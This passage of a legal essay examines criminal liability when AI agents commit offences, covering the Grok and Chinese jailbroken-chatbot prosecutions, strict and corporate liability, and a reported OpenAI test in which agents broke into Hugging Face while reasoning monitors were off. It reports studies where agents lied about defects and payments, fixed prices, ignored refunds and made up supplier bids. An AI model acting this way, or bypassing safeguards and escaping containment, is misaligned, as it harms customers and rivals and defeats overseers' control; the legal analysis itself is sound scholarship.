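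On 6 May 2026, the case moved to investigating judges. The Paris prosecution office's list of suspected offences (Parquet de Paris, 2026) includes complicity in possessing sexual images of minors and in distributing them as an organised group. It also includes distributing sexual deepfakes without consent and denying crimes against humanity using Grok, but does not describe these as complicity. Prosecutors may therefore be treating X as a perpetrator of those offences. This would be easier to do with X than with most developers, because Grok's output appeared on X's own platform.

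Complicity in French law requires knowing assistance, so much may depend on what the companies knew and when. Prosecutors say experts they consulted believe safeguards could have prevented the output, according to Devdiscourse's *Why are French prosecutors investigating Elon Musk's X?*. This suggests carelessness but does not prove knowledge. The publicity in early January is better evidence of knowledge, since anyone running Grok after that would almost certainly have known about the images. X can cite the restrictions it announced on 14 January as proof that it did not want the images, although later checks found the restrictions did not fully work.

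The prosecutors have asked the judges to place Elon Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step short of trial. Musk did not attend a voluntary interview in April, and had earlier called the investigation "politically motivated" (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). X denies wrongdoing. In late August, Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to face formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026).

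### Convictions in China

Chinese courts have gone further and convicted developers over what their systems produced. The Shanghai case concerned AlienChat, a companion chatbot that two men and their associates launched in 2023. They connected it to a language model developed abroad and rewrote the system prompt to get past the model's restrictions. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the app had about 24,000 paying users and took in more than 3.6 million yuan (roughly $500,000). In a sample of 150 paying users, 141 had conversations that examiners classed as obscene.

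In September 2025, a court convicted the two men of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. They appealed, arguing that they had changed the prompts to make conversations livelier and more emotional. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* notes that their review process covered only the characters' backgrounds, not what users and the chatbot wrote. On 3 December 2026, the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit but kept the sentences. The judgment is final, according to 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*.

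A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained its reasoning in a similar conviction. 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in a national legal newspaper, describes six people who jailbroke a model and sold a service that generated sexual text and images. The service had produced more than 370,000 still images. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output and had directly caused it. It gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

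Both courts convicted the developers as perpetrators, so they did not need to find a guilty user. Users who generated obscene material for their own amusement were not producing it for profit, so if the developers had been treated as accessories, there might have been no offence for them to assist. The Yuyao judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that "technical neutrality" does not protect a developer who deliberately alters a model's safety mechanisms.

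On the facts, these defendants resemble Backpage more than FedEx. They removed safeguards and sold the result, and obscene output was a large part of what customers received. Their convictions are therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a general-purpose developer whose safeguards a user defeats, and weaker still for one whose agent chooses an unlawful method that nobody requested. The Yuyao court's emphasis on control could still worry such a developer, since every developer builds the framework within which its users act. But the court also relied on the fact that the defendants had kept testing and rewriting the prompts until the model produced what they wanted to sell.

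## Strict liability offences

A strict liability offence requires no proof of fault for at least one of its elements. In the English case of *Callow v Tillstone* (1900), a butcher asked a vet to examine a carcass before he put the meat on sale, and the vet carelessly passed it as sound. The butcher was guilty of offering unsound meat for sale, although he had taken reasonable care. Offences like this remove the main obstacle to convicting someone for what an AI agent does, because the prosecution does not have to prove that any human intended or foresaw it.

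The vet successfully appealed his own conviction for aiding the butcher. He had only been negligent, and an accessory must know the relevant facts even if the perpetrator need not. A developer who wrongly assures a customer that an agent is safe is in a similar position.

Strict liability also exists in tort, the law of compensation for private wrongs. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed it for harm from advanced AI, so that even the most careful developers would have to compensate victims. A criminal conviction needs a stronger justification than a tort judgment because it condemns the defendant and can lead to prison, while a tort judgment shifts the cost of an injury from the victim to someone else.

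### When courts read a statute as requiring no fault

Legislatures often define an offence without mentioning a state of mind, and courts must then decide whether the omission was deliberate. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range and sold them for $84. He worked in broad daylight and told investigators he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge would not let the jury consider this, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Because theft had always required a guilty mind, the Court would not assume that Congress had dropped the requirement merely by leaving it out of the statute.

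The Court contrasted theft with "public welfare offenses", such as selling adulterated milk. Legislatures created many of these in response to new dangers from factories, faster traffic and mass-produced food. The accused could usually have prevented the harm with reasonable care, and a conviction normally brought a small penalty and little disgrace. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, had accepted such offences where the punishment was a moderate fine, but left open whether they could be punished with prison.

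In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that had been altered to fire automatically, but he said he did not know this. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute did not mention fault. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically. It reasoned that people who handle grenades or narcotics should expect strict regulation, but Americans have long owned guns lawfully. The heavy penalty also suggested that Congress had not meant to punish innocent owners.

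An AI agent that books travel is more like an ordinary rifle than a grenade, since people widely use such software for lawful purposes. A hacking model with its safeguards switched off is more like the grenade. If Congress created an offence without mentioning fault, courts would be more likely to read it as strict liability if it covered only such hacking models.

English courts also presume that an offence requires fault. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed a teacher's conviction for being concerned in the management of premises where people smoked cannabis. She had sublet rooms in a farmhouse and visited only occasionally, and the prosecution accepted that she knew nothing about the cannabis. The House of Lords confirmed in *B v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000) that the presumption applies unless Parliament excludes it expressly or by necessary implication.

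The presumption of mens rea did not protect the defendants in the Privy Council's *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984). They were charged with materially departing from approved plans after a building collapsed. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* notes that there was no evidence they realised the change was material. Lord Scarman said that only a statute dealing with an issue of social concern, such as public safety, can displace the presumption, and that strict liability must also help achieve the statute's purpose by encouraging greater vigilance. The offences carried up to three years in prison, but this heavy penalty did not rule out strict liability.

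Lord Scarman's point about vigilance supports strict liability offences for companies that can test and monitor their agents, but it gives less support to punishing a user for a defect that no check would have revealed.

### The due-diligence defence

Canada has a middle form of liability, in which the prosecution does not have to prove fault but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving reasonable care. It comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its refuse, and the company polluted the water by piling the refuse over freshwater springs near a creek. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors also charged the city, which had taken no part in the disposal.

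| Type of offence in Canada | What the prosecution must prove | Can the defendant rely on having taken care? |
|---|---|---|
| True crime | The act and the fault element | Care may help to show that the fault element was missing |
| Strict liability | The act | Yes, by proving reasonable care or a reasonable mistake of fact |
| Absolute liability | The act | No |

The Court held that public welfare offences normally belong to the middle category. It sent the case back for a new trial, where the city could try to prove it was not at fault. The defendant must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not.

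The case is a useful model for AI agents because the city had delegated the work. The Court said that an employer who relies on this defence must have set up a proper system to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make it work. A company that uses an AI agent could similarly have to explain what limits it set and how it checked them. The explanation would then come from the company, which usually has the best records, and prosecutors would not have to establish why the agent acted as it did.

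The due diligence defence can be hard to apply. *Due Diligence in Environmental Offences* reports that appeal courts have overturned many Canadian decisions because lower courts had misapplied it. England has no general due diligence defence, but many of its statutes include one.

### Responsible corporate officers

In the United States, managers can be personally guilty of some strict liability offences under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) concerned a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, some of them mislabelled or adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, although there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4, holding that everyone with "a responsible share" in the unlawful transaction commits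 the offence. It reasoned that Congress had chosen to put the hardship on people who could find out about the danger rather than on a public that could not.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what the government must prove. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about signs of rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore the next year, and some contaminated food was still there in March 1972. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

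Besides the violation, the government must prove that the defendant's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent it or correct it promptly, and that they failed to do so. A job title alone does not prove this. The doctrine applies to more than chief executives, so the manager of a single warehouse could be guilty. Defendants can argue that they were powerless, because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". They must produce some evidence of this, but the government still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power to act. Three judges dissented because they thought the jury instructions had allowed a conviction based on Park's position alone. They accepted the majority's standard, which they described as one of negligence.

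The 1970 letter badly damaged Park's defence because largely the same people were responsible for sanitation at both warehouses. An executive who lets an AI agent manage a food warehouse's refrigeration after the agent has failed at another site would face similar evidence. The executive could rarely claim that prevention was impossible, because the company chose to give the agent control and could have kept a manual override. A junior manager whose superiors had forbidden anyone to switch the agent off would have a better argument.

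The doctrine does not turn a crime that requires fault into a strict liability offence. An OpenAI executive is therefore not guilty of hacking Hugging Face merely because they had authority over the tests.

### Strict offences that an AI agent could trigger today

Even a strict liability offence needs a person who does the forbidden act. Kingston describes Hallevy's example of a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit. Hallevy suggests that the law might hold the AI program liable, since speeding is a strict liability offence. But a court cannot convict a program, so it must decide which person, if any, was driving. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the relevant provisions are in force, the person in the driving seat will not be guilty of speeding while an authorised self-driving system is in control. A regulator can instead penalise the company responsible for the system.

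Other existing offences could apply to a business that uses an AI agent.

| What the agent does | Law that may apply | Is there a due-diligence defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Releases waste water above a permitted limit | Environmental Permitting Regulations 2016 (England and Wales) | No |
| Ships food from a contaminated warehouse | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (US) | No, but officers can argue that prevention was impossible |
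| Approves a recipe that makes food unsafe | Food Safety Act 1990 (Great Britain) | Yes |
| Puts a manufacturer's unsafe product on sale | General Product Safety Regulations 2005 (UK) | Yes |
| Manages other people's investments without authorisation | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (UK) | Yes |
| Runs a pyramid scheme | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (UK) | Yes |

Krook's conclusion that the user who asked for "lots of money" is not liable is much less secure in Britain, where the law bans pyramid schemes as an unfair commercial practice. A trader who runs one can be guilty without intending to defraud anyone. The prosecution would have to show that the scheme was part of the user's business, which is arguable when the agent set it up without the user's knowledge. If the prosecution showed this, the user would have to prove that they took all reasonable precautions,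 which would be difficult after leaving an agent alone for weeks with money and the power to hire people.

Fraud and hacking are not strict liability offences. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act expressly state the fault they require, so courts do not have to infer it. If a legislature created a new theft or fraud offence without mentioning fault, *Morissette* and *Sweet v Parsley* suggest that courts would still require it. No existing strict liability offence clearly covers the Hugging Face intrusion.

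### A plant that exceeds its discharge limit

Suppose a dairy lets an AI agent run its wastewater plant and tells it to reduce the electricity bill. The dairy's permit limits the daily average to 5 mg of ammonia per litre. Blowers that push air into the tanks help to remove the ammonia but use a lot of power, so the agent slows them for eight hours each night. The plant releases water with 12 mg per litre during those eight hours and 3 mg during the other sixteen. If the flow is steady, the daily average is (8 × 12 + 16 × 3) ÷ 24 = 6 mg per litre. Staff take only one sample a day, at noon, when the level is 3 mg, so nobody knows the plant is breaking the limit.

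| Law | Must the prosecution or regulator prove fault? | Likely result for the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No | Guilty, although its precautions may reduce the sentence |
| Canada, under the *Sault Ste. Marie* rule | No | Guilty unless it proves due diligence |
| US Clean Water Act, civil penalty | No | Liable to pay, without a conviction |
| US Clean Water Act, criminal offence | Yes, at least negligence | Guilty only if the government proves that it was careless |

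In England, the dairy would struggle to argue that the agent broke the chain of causation. The company in *Empress Car* was guilty even though a stranger opened the tap, whereas the dairy itself put the agent in charge of the blowers.

A Canadian court would ask what the dairy had done to prevent the breach. One sample at noon is weak evidence of care when the agent controls the plant all night and has instructions to save power. The dairy would have a much better defence if it had set a minimum blower speed that the agent could not change and installed a continuous ammonia sensor with an alarm. If both had failed because of a hidden manufacturing fault, the defence might well succeed. The dairy could not rely simply on the agent's choice being unpredictable, because a working minimum speed would have prevented the breach whatever the agent chose.

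The developer is harder to hold liable. Like the vet, it would normally lack the knowledge required of an accessory. But under English law more than one person can be guilty of causing the same pollution, so a prosecutor might charge a developer that ran the agent remotely. This argument would be weaker against a developer that only sold the software.

### Keepers of dangerous animals

Krook suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keepers of some animals liable for harm the animals do. The user of an AI agent would be its keeper. The agent might count as dangerous if it was known to commit crimes, lacked safeguards or used an open-source model that nobody had tested against attack. Krook acknowledges that a user may have no reason to think an agent is dangerous if it has never misbehaved.

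This difficulty arises under only part of the Act. The keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, can be liable even if that animal has always been gentle, but for other species, such as dogs, the keeper's knowledge of the individual animal matters. Krook combines the two rules. A legislature could treat certain kinds of AI model like tigers and make their users liable from the first incident. It would then have to decide in advance which models were dangerous, even though a model's behaviour can change a great deal with the tools and instructions a user gives it.

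The Animals Act also provides only for compensation. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a closer model for criminal law. Under it, an owner can be guilty without fault if their dog is dangerously out of control, and the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the dog kills someone. But in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), where police broke down a man's front door and his dog ran out and attacked them, the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. It held that an owner is guilty only if something they did or failed to do contributed to the dog being out of control. A similar rule for AI agents could protect a user if a hacker stole their agent, but probably not if the user had given the agent unnecessary access to a bank account.

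### Common knowledge and systemic risks

Krook also proposes strict liability for users and human taskers for "common knowledge risks", but does not say how courts would identify these risks. If courts asked what an ordinary person would have foreseen, the offence would be one of negligence. It would be strict if a regulator published a list of risky uses, such as letting an agent sell investments unsupervised, and users were liable for any harm resulting from a listed use.

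Taskers are poor candidates for strict liability because they usually cannot see or control the wider plan. The teacher in *Sweet v Parsley*, whose conviction was quashed, was the offenders' landlady and so had a closer connection to them than a tasker usually has to the people behind the plan.

Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers in cases of systemic harm, meaning harm to a whole society, economy or infrastructure. Krook compares developers to chemical manufacturers, who can be liable without fault if their products contaminate air or water. Krook acknowledges that even a diligent developer might be unable to comply fully, because people can still jailbreak AI models after more than twenty years of research on such attacks.

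Another weakness of the chemical comparison is that a factory can measure its discharge against a limit, but "systemic harm" has no agreed measure. Developers must be able to tell what the law forbids, and an offence based on a specific event, such as an agent escaping from the developer's network, would give them much clearer notice.

### No-fault liability for whoever deploys an AI

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, goes further than Krook by proposing that anyone who deploys an AI model should be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. Where an offence requires intent, the court would look for intent in the AI. OpenAI would therefore be guilty of hacking Hugging Face, and a person who ran an open model at home could be guilty of any crimes it committed.

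This approach still requires intent but attributes the AI's intent to a person who may not have shared it, so it differs from ordinary strict liability. One reader objected by analogy that a dog owner should perhaps pay for a bite victim's stitches, but the law should not treat the owner as having intentionally bitten the victim.

The post's author replied that companies would normally pay fines, chief executives would rarely go to prison, and individuals could receive more lenient treatment. Another reader asked why criminal law was needed at all in that case, and pointed out that individuals could protect themselves by setting up a limited company to run the AI. The author answered that criminal law already exists and should apply to what AI agents do. That does not explain what a conviction would add to compensation or a civil penalty. Another argument for the proposal is that companies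 would no longer avoid collecting evidence of danger for fear of proving their own negligence, but this applies equally to civil liability.

### Punishment without fault

The main objection to strict liability offences is that they punish people who have done nothing blameworthy. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in his *Dotterweich* dissent that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone who knew of no wrongdoing. The Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable* defends some of these offences. It describes them as based on the theory that industrialisation had caused more harm than tort law could compensate, so the state needed to intervene.

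One reply to the objection is to allow only fines. This fits the reasons the US Supreme Court gave in *Morissette*, but actual penalties are not always so light. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although there was no proof they knew the eggs were contaminated. A new offence for AI agents would therefore have to exclude prison expressly. Canada's constitution already does this in part, since its Supreme Court held in 1985 that a law cannot combine absolute liability with possible imprisonment.

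Another reply is that people who enter a regulated business accept strict rules in return for permission to operate. The Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Park*, noting that executives take on their positions voluntarily. This is a good argument for a company that runs a chemical plant or develops powerful AI models under a licence, but it is much less convincing for a shopkeeper who uses an AI agent to answer emails.

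A due-diligence defence answers the objection more directly because it lets careful defendants avoid conviction. But defendants must prove they were careful, so the defence fails if the court thinks it equally likely that a user was careful or careless. This burden is easier to justify for a large company with detailed records than for an individual who kept none.

If such an offence had covered intrusions by AI agents in July 2026, OpenAI could have pointed to the precautions it took before restarting its tests, but it would have had to explain why it ran the tests without the monitors that read the agents' reasoning. A court could have judged those precautions without finding that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion or knew it would happen.

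## Corporate criminal liability

A company has no body or mind of its own, so a court needs rules of attribution to decide when a person's act and state of mind count as the company's. Under the ordinary rules, the court first identifies a human being who has committed an offence, then decides whether the company is also liable. When an AI agent does the work, it may do something that would be a crime if an employee did it, without any employee having committed an offence.

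### From the employee to the company

US federal law has the broadest rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). A company commits an offence if an employee or other representative commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule for crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a traffic manager secretly refunded part of the published freight charges to sugar companies. The company is liable even if the employee is junior or the company had forbidden the crime. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a fund for attracting conventions. The hotel's managers had told him not to do this, but Hilton was still guilty of an antitrust offence.

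English courts traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice usually meant its board. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder at the advertised reduced price and charged a customer full price. Its manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken care and "another person" was at fault. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was another person, not Tesco. The rule favoured large companies, because their directors are furthest from the daily work. In 2018, a court held that even Barclays' chief executive and finance director were not its directing mind for a deal over which the board had kept control.

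Parliament has since widened the rule twice. From December 2023, a company was guilty of fraud, bribery and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager committed them. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extends this to every criminal offence. A senior manager is "an individual" who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. A briefing by the law firm CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, gives the example of a senior manager who authorises hacking to gather intelligence on a competitor.

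| Rule | Whose offence counts as the company's | Must the person mean to benefit the company? | Are good precautions a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Any employee's or other representative's, within the scope of the job | Yes, at least partly | No |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.07(1)(c) | One that the board or a senior manager commits, authorises or recklessly tolerates | The manager must act on the company's behalf | No |
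| England, traditional rule | The directing mind's | No | No, unless the offence has such a defence |
| England, since 29 June 2026 | Any senior manager's, within actual or apparent authority | No | No, unless the offence has such a defence |

The new English rule can produce odd results. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a company could be guilty of fraud because a senior manager diverted the company's own money. But prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by late May 2026.

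Section 250 attributes a senior manager's fault, including recklessness, to the company. If a senior manager recklessly deploys an AI agent that burns out a customer's machines, the company can be guilty of criminal damage. The company is not liable through this section if the manager lacks the fault that the offence requires.

OpenAI would therefore probably not be guilty of the Hugging Face intrusion under any of these rules. Nothing published shows that an employee intended the access, so there is no hacking offence to attribute to the company. Section 250 had been in force for eight days when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and a senior manager may well have approved the restart, but the company would be liable under that section only if the manager had committed an offence. The agents do not count as senior managers, because software is not "an individual". Software is also not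 a "person" under the general definition in US federal statutes, which covers companies and human beings, as *Operational Agency* notes.

### Agents in business simulations

This gap matters because AI agents may behave badly when running a business. *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (Nair, 2026) describes a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. Agents in commercial simulations misrepresented product defects, invented company policies and coordinated prices, although nobody had told them to deceive. Nair gives no numbers, but the findings closely match those in a working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, which is probably the same study.

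Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment that Soltes and Jung ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business settings. They had 20 commercial models run a vending machine for a simulated year, some alone and some in competition with three others. Each agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. The instructions were to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Agents paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for computation, so even considering a refund request cost money. Some began ignoring the requests. Three agents formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one found another undercutting the agreed prices.

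In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured how common such conduct was in the competitive version. They used an AI model to classify emails between rival agents, and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat.

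| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Emails examined | 2,583, from 13 models in 20 simulations |
| Misaligned emails | 12.6% |
| Range between models | 3.5% to 38.1% |
| Simulations with at least one misaligned email | 20 of 20 |
| Agents that sent at least one during their simulated year | 59 of 79 |
| Misaligned emails whose available reasoning confirmed the intent | 33 of 218 |

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and about 21% involved collusion. One agent emailed a rival to propose prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, "to keep margins healthy for everyone". If human managers had agreed on those prices, their employers could have faced criminal antitrust charges in the United States.

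Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately. Li and colleagues' data support this more strongly for collusion than for lying. The confirmed cases of intent were concentrated in collusion, and none of the 131 false factual claims with available reasoning was confirmed as intentional. All 137 false claims about payments concerned facts that the agent could have checked in its bank records, and in 73% of these cases it had read those records within the previous simulated day. These claims could have been due to deceit or confusion. Li and colleagues saw only summaries of the agents' reasoning, so they may have missed some intent. They also found 69 emails that seemed innocent, but the agent's reasoning showed that it knew it was misrepresenting something.

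Most of these models are now old, and the 12.6% is not a crime rate, since manipulating a business rival is often legal. But a company that put such an agent in charge of sales could plausibly end up with a price-fixing agreement that none of its staff made or knew about.

### Adding up what employees knew

Even without AI, large companies can divide work so finely that no single employee knows enough to be guilty. Krook relates this to the "many hands" problem in business ethics, where many people contribute to a bad outcome and none is clearly responsible. One solution is to treat the company as knowing everything its employees know between them, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The law required banks to report cash withdrawals of that size, but the bank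 did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction.

The court still required proof that the bank had broken the law wilfully, and found it in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Other American courts have been wary of going further. In a 2010 civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, a federal appeals court refused to let a jury combine what innocent employees knew to show that the company had acted knowingly. English courts rejected the idea altogether. When the owner of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* stood trial for manslaughter over a 1987 disaster that killed 193 people, the case failed because no single senior person was guilty.

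Adding together what its employees knew would strengthen the evidence that OpenAI was reckless. Different staff dealt with the warnings of May, June and early July, and the leaders of the July response may not have connected them, but the company would count as having known about them all.

Combining employees' knowledge, as *Bank of New England* allows, still would not make OpenAI guilty of hacking. No employee knew any of the facts that would together amount to knowledge that agents would enter Hugging Face, and several people's awareness of a risk does not add up to an intention. A prosecutor would have to count what the agents knew as well, and the rule covers only employees' knowledge.

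### Failure to prevent an offence

For some crimes, Britain makes a company liable for failing to prevent the offence instead of attributing the offence itself to the company. Parliament did this for bribery in 2010 and, in 2017, for helping others evade tax. A similar fraud offence came into force on 1 September 2025, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2026).

Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes an organisation guilty if:

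- it is large, meaning it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees;
- a person associated with it commits a listed fraud offence;
- that person intends to benefit the organisation or someone to whom they provide services on its behalf;
- the organisation cannot prove that it had reasonable prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none.

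An associated person can be an employee, an agent, a subsidiary or anyone else who "performs services for or on behalf of the body". An AI agent performs services in the everyday sense, but no court has decided whether it can be an associated person. The wording suggests that it cannot. The associate must be "a person" and must commit a fraud offence, which an AI agent cannot do in law. (The "agent" in the statute is a legal representative, such as a sales agent.)

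A company that develops AI can be an associated person, because companies are legal persons. If it runs a bank's AI customer-service agent, it performs services for the bank. But the bank could be guilty of failing to prevent fraud only if the developer itself committed fraud, so the prosecution would again need to prove that a human had the required fault.

*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation of competing coffee businesses, illustrates the gap. Two agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran rival roasters with a revenue target. They sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so each booked $30,000 of revenue from a pointless exchange. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, it refused because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Each pairing was run only three times, which is too few to show reliably how often this would happen.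 If two human sales directors at large English companies dishonestly inflated revenue like this, both companies could be guilty unless they proved that they had reasonable procedures. If AI agents did it and no employee knew, neither company would be guilty, even without such procedures.

A company is at greater risk when an employee approves what the AI produces. Under English law, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a statement they know "is or might be" untrue, intending to cause a gain or loss. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The director knows the contract is not signed and expects to blame the AI if anyone complains. The negotiations then fail. WilmerHale thinks investigators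 would examine the director's prompts, training and opportunities to check the draft, and would largely disregard the fact that the AI wrote it.

That director is probably also a senior manager. If so, the company could be guilty of the fraud itself under section 250, and having reasonable procedures would be no defence. But if the AI had published the announcement without anyone's approval, there might be no fraud at all, and there would be no approver through whom the company could be guilty.

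The offence cannot apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because hacking is not one of the listed offences. Ministers can extend the list, but only to offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already on it and certain money-laundering offences. A new offence of failing to prevent hacking would not cover the intrusion either if it used the same definition of an associated person.

### Corporate culture

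Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to find fault in the company itself. Where an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a company has that fault element if it authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecution can prove this from the conduct of the board or a senior manager. It can also do so by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" with the relevant law, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices in the whole company or in the part where the conduct took place.

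If a company's written policy bans price-fixing, but managers reward whichever sales agent earns the most and never ask how, the Code allows a court to consider that practice despite the policy. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a later version of the vending-machine test, the agents could write to management, but every message got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon". This could also count as evidence of a poor culture. In that test, Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

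Prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions, so there is little case law on how to prove a culture, and none on AI agents. The Code also requires an employee, agent or officer to carry out the physical elements of the offence. If the AI agent is a tool, a court could treat its conduct as that of the staff who ran it.

If Australian law applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, prosecutors would have a better chance under this rule than under any of those above, because they would not have to find a guilty individual. They could point to the restart on 7 July and the monitors that were not running. OpenAI would reply that it had prohibited other methods of attack and closed the escape routes it knew about. OpenAI would probably win on the published facts, because they suggest a culture that was too relaxed about containment, not one that tolerated breaking into other companies.

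The Code's rule on negligence fits the facts much better. A court can combine the conduct of many employees and ask whether the company as a whole was negligent, even if no individual was. Evidence of negligence can include a lack of adequate systems for getting information to the people who needed it. OpenAI's failure to put its earlier warnings together could be an example. However, negligence is not enough for the hacking offences.

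### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company's systems reveal its state of mind. A system is an organised way of doing something, such as a sales process or a method of charging fees. People design systems to achieve results, so a court can treat a system's purpose as the company's intention. Suppose a bank's software charges customers every month for advice they never receive, and the bank keeps it running for years. On Bant's view, the bank intends to charge them, even if no current employee has ever thought about it.

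The High Court of Australia considered a similar problem in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case under consumer law. A vocational college received government loan money for students who stayed enrolled past a certain date. Some of its recruiters signed up people who did not understand they were taking on debt. The college used to phone students to check their enrolment and withdraw those who had not begun the course, but it removed both safeguards when enrolments fell. The High Court held that the college had acted unconscionably, and some judges drew on Bant's work in discussing how to find a company's state of mind. A senior executive who knew of the risk was also liable, so the case does not establish that a system alone is enough.

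Bant's approach suits automated processes that repeatedly produce the same result. It is harder to apply to AI agents because they choose new means for each task. If a company tells an agent to increase sales and the agent invents a fraud, the fraud is not yet part of any system the company has designed. But if the company sees the same fraud in the results of a hundred runs and keeps using the agent without changes, the fraud has become part of its system, and it is reasonable to infer that the company intends it.

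OpenAI, like the college, switched off safeguards that would have prevented harm. But the college's income depended on enrolling the people its safeguards would have kept out, whereas breaking into another company did not help OpenAI's test. The purpose of OpenAI's system was to measure hacking skill on approved targets. Systems intentionality would therefore probably not show that OpenAI intended the intrusion. The result might be different if OpenAI had kept running the test after learning that it led to break-ins.

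### Algorithms as part of the company

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed two ways of holding companies responsible for their algorithms. In "The Extended Corporate Mind" (*North Carolina Law Review*, 2020), he starts from a theory by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Diamantis argues that an algorithm can similarly be part of a company's mind if the company relies on it much as it relies on its employees' thinking.

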